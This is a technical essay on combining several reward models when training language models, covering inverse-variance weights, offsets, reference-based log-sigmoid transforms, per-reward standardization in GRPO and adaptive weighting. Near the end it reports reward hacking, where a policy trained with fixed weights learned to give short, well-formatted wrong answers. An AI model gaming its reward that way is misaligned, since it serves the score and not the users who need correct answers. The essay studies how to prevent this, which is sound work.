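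Economists face a similar problem when they combine several outcomes into one index. Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, notes that inverse-variance weights are justified if every outcome gives an unbiased estimate of the same effect. Otherwise the total error also includes a bias, which depends on what the index is supposed to measure. Lau reanalyses an experiment in Ghana on whether cash transfers increased social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Weights computed from the correlations among six outcomes gave a positive effect, significant at the 1% level, partly because the outcome with the largest negative effect had the most negative weight. With non-negative weights chosen to minimize variance, the effect was smaller and not significant even at the 10% level. It became significant at the 5% level when two of the outcomes were assumed to be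 sufficiently less informative, an assumption that had to come from knowledge of the subject.

In machine learning, inverse-variance weights are common for training losses. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, train one network on several tasks and derive this loss for two tasks with normally distributed errors:

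$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2}\lVert y_1 - f_1\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\sigma_2^2}\lVert y_2 - f_2\rVert^2 + \log \sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the predictions, and the network learns $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Switching a task from metres to centimetres multiplies both its squared error and its variance by 10,000, so their ratio stays the same. A reward is not squared, so dividing it by a variance gives a result that still depends on the reward's units. *ReAlign* (2026), a method for re-ranking items, uses such uncertainty weights only to balance the training losses of its objectives, and uses separate importance weights to add up the predicted values.

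### Changing the unit changes the trade-off

Multiply one reward by $c$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ across ensemble members grows by the same factor. Its inverse-variance contribution becomes

$$\frac{c\,r}{c^2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{r}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose response A is 1 point more helpful than response B, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B is 2 points more harmless, with a standard deviation of 1. The inverse-variance weights are 4 and 1, so A leads by $4 - 2 = 2$. Multiplying all helpfulness scores by 4 changes the helpfulness gap to 4, its standard deviation to 2 and its weight to 0.25. Helpfulness then contributes only 1, so B leads by 1. Making the weights sum to one would divide both contributions by the same number, so B would still lead.

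A larger scale gives a reward more influence in a plain sum but less in a sum with inverse-variance weights. If a helpfulness model's scale grew only because the model trained for longer, helpfulness would have less influence on the policy.

Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance solves the unit problem. In the example, helpfulness contributes $1/0.5 = 2$ and harmlessness $2/1 = 2$, so the responses tie in any unit. But the trade-off then depends on the size of the training set. If developers collect four times as many helpfulness comparisons and the standard deviation halves, helpfulness contributes 4 and A wins. The new labels double the weight on helpfulness, although all they did was make its estimate more precise. How much a quality should matter is a value judgment and shouldn't depend on the amount of data.

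Once developers have chosen $a_1$ and $a_2$, they can justifiably use uncertainty to reduce the influence of a noisy score. Suppose true helpfulness gaps are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and each observed gap includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate of the true gap is then the observed gap times $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, an observed gap of 2 counts as 1. Changing the unit of helpfulness doesn't change this ratio, and $a_1$ still determines how much a point of true helpfulness is worth. Developers must also choose the coefficients before applying a variance penalty, because the penalty applies to the uncertainty of the total.

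### An offset can reverse the choice

The weights may also differ between responses, for example if developers compute each reward's variance separately for each response. Suppose response P scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, with variances of 1 and 4, so its weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Response Q scores 0 and 1, with variances of 4 and 1, so its weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows their totals for different zero points.

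| Zero point | Total for P | Total for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.6 | 0.8 | P |
| 3 added to every harmlessness score | 2.2 | 3.2 | Q |
| Average of P and Q | 0.7 | 0.2 | P |
| Q as the reference response | 1.4 | 0 | P |
| P as the reference response | 0 | 0.4 | Q |

Adding 3 to every harmlessness score for the prompt changes no predicted preference, but it raises P's total by 0.6 and Q's by 2.4. Adding a constant $C$ to one reward changes P's lead by $C$ times the difference between P's and Q's weights on that reward. Here, adding any constant above 1.33 to the harmlessness scores would make Q win.

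The last three rows show that removing the offset before weighting is not enough. The totals no longer depend on the model's arbitrary constant, but they depend on which response developers choose as zero. If both responses get the same weights, for example 0.5 and 0.5, P leads by 0.5 in every row. The weights can still vary from prompt to prompt without offsets affecting the choice between responses. Pointwise variances would be a poor basis even for these weights, because they include the spread of the members' own offsets.

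### The probability of beating a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the weighted sum with a function that offsets cannot affect. For each quality $k$, they choose a reference response $y_k^{\text{ref}}$ and call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. The combined reward is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_k^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

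Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on that quality. The formula follows from the goal of training a policy to answer as the starting model would if we kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good. A policy trained with a KL coefficient of 1 multiplies the original probability by $e^u$, so $u$ must be the logarithm of the probability of being good. If the judgements about different qualities are independent for a given response, the probability of being good in every way is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

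The transformation favours balanced responses. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Their log-odds have the same sum, so a plain sum of rewards ranks them equally. The transformed reward multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 1.8. The transformation also limits the gain from very high scores. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's relative probability by 10 under the raw reward, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one.

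A small increase in a reward raises $u$ by that increase times the probability that people would prefer the reference, so the effective weight is 0.5 for a response that ties with the reference and 0.1 for one that beats it 90% of the time. These weights differ between responses, as in the example of P and Q. But they depend only on the gap between the response's score and the reference's, so a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels.

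The choice of references determines the trade-off. If both references score 0 in the original example, P's probability of being good in both ways is $0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.44$, and Q's is $0.5 \times 0.73 = 0.37$. If the helpfulness reference scores −3 instead, nearly every response is helpful enough. The probabilities become 0.50 for P and 0.70 for Q, so Q ranks higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and adjust the references where others would adjust weights.

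They tested the method with 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, comparing it with a weighted sum of the raw rewards that used the best of nine weights. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better in best-of-n with up to 191 samples and in reinforcement learning. It did better even when the policy had moved little, where overoptimization is mild, and its advantage grew at high KL divergence. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which optimizes for success on both qualities at once. The larger model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors.

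A further test, for helpfulness alone, applied each part of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as theory predicts, because the reference is constant within a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward. Free offsets could explain this, since a score of zero can mean a poor response to one prompt and an excellent response to another. But a threshold of zero could also be too high or too low for most prompts, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

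The method does not remove scale. If a model's scores are twice as large as they should be, a true 88% chance of beating the reference becomes 98%, and further improvement in that quality soon adds little to the combined score. The method also assumes that the qualities are independent, which cannot be checked by comparing responses on each quality separately. If a response has a 50% chance of being good on each of two qualities, the formula gives a 25% chance that it is good on both, but the true chance is 50% if the same annotators approve of it on both.

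### Normalizing each reward within a group

With several rewards, GRPO usually standardizes their total within each group of responses to a prompt. Several recent methods standardize each reward separately before adding:

$$A(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k(x,y) - \text{mean}_k(x)}{\text{sd}_k(x)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. This standard deviation measures how much the responses differ in quality $k$ and not how uncertain their scores are. Within a group, all responses have the same weights, so offsets cancel, and so does each reward's scale.

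Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when developers add raw rewards before standardizing them, the reward with the larger variance dominates training. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training. If each reward is standardized before they are added, both correlations are 0.71. They trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and the policy eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A separate language model rated this policy's output above the original model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the policy trained with separate standardization.

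*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a final normalization over the whole batch. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose a prompt has two sampled responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better response a standardized score of 0.71 whether it earns one more point than the other or two. GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Over five runs on a tool-use task, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These rewards came from fixed rules, so the experiments support GDPO's handling of scale but don't test how it handles free offsets.

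Giving rewards equal influence is a choice about the trade-off between them, and it can be a bad one. Standardization inflates trivial differences, so in a group of two responses, with the rewards weighted equally, a negligible advantage in harmlessness cancels a large advantage in helpfulness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for training, that dividing by a small spread amplifies the noise in the policy's updates. Dividing by the group's spread can also distort priorities that developers have expressed through the size of each reward, as *Plan-R1* (2025) notes for trajectory planning.

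Developers therefore have to apply importance weights after standardizing. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that standardization cancels any coefficient applied beforehand. In its experiments, changing the coefficient on an auxiliary reward over a tenfold range made no difference, and training collapsed every time.

Correlated rewards also count more than once. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is independent, the standardized sum has a correlation of 0.89 with the duplicated reward and 0.45 with the other. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses correlations between rewards to correct the size of the total. When combined with GDPO, it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so the duplicated reward keeps its extra influence.

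Weights may not produce the intended priorities even when they are applied in the right place. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, where staying under the limit is much easier than answering correctly. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. They then set the priority directly by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a hard competition benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

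### Weights that change during training

Other methods adjust the weights during training, and they differ in how they treat a large spread. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group of responses, on the grounds that these rewards carry a stronger learning signal. Inverse-variance weighting would give them less weight, but the variance it uses describes measurement error. A reward can vary between responses because the responses differ in quality or because the reward is noisy, and the spread alone does not distinguish these causes.

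*SAW* (2026) measures spread by the standard deviation divided by the mean, which it calls scale-invariant. Rescaling the scores does leave this ratio unchanged, but shifting them changes it. For a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5. Adding 3 to every score lowers it to 0.125, and subtracting 1 makes the mean zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The measure suits rewards with a meaningful zero, such as the share of tests passed, but not scores learned only from comparisons.

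In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio but first rescale all rewards to between 0 and 1. Their method raises the weight of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. The table gives average scores out of 100.

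| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

With fixed weights, the policy learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Most users would prefer the model trained with adaptive weights, even though its average reward is lower. They would be valuing accuracy above format and length, and none of the three rewards encodes that ranking.

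### Labels that cover several qualities at once

To learn the trade-off, developers need people to compare responses overall. They can then fit

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(a_1\,\Delta_1 + a_2\,\Delta_2\big),$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the gaps in the two rewards between $y$ and $y'$. Offsets cancel in the gaps. If the helpfulness scores double, the fitted $a_1$ halves and the predictions stay the same, so the units no longer matter.

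Suppose 73% of people prefer a response that is 1 point more helpful and equally harmless. This gives $a_1 = 1$. On another pair, one response is 2 points more helpful but 1 point less harmless, and people are evenly split. Then $2a_1 = a_2$, so a point of harmlessness is worth 2 points of helpfulness. The second pair helps determine the relative weights because the qualities conflict. When one response is clearly better on both, nearly everyone chooses it whatever the relative weights. The ratio of the helpfulness gap to the harmlessness gap must also vary across pairs. If every extra point of helpfulness came with half a point less harmlessness, the data would determine only $a_1 - a_2/2$.

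Developers should fit the two coefficients together rather than map each reward separately to a common target, such as a rating of overall quality, and add the results. If helpful responses in the calibration data also tend to be harmless, the separately fitted harmlessness curve also reflects the effect of helpfulness, so adding the results counts that effect twice.

The fitted coefficients depend on both what people value and how accurate each reward is. Random errors in the helpfulness scores weaken their relationship with people's choices, so $a_1$ is smaller than it would be with perfect scores. This helps predict choices with those particular reward models, and it lets uncertainty reduce a reward's influence without replacing the value judgement. After developers retrain the helpfulness model on more data, they need to fit the coefficients again, even if people's values have not changed.

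The formula also assumes one rate of exchange for all prompts. People may accept a small risk of offence in a comic poem but almost no risk of harm in advice about medication. Developers can fit separate coefficients for different kinds of prompts, but each kind then needs its own overall comparisons. Annotators may also disagree about the rate. If half of them would give up 1 point of helpfulness for a point of harmlessness and half would give up 3, the pooled coefficients give an intermediate rate that matches neither group's.
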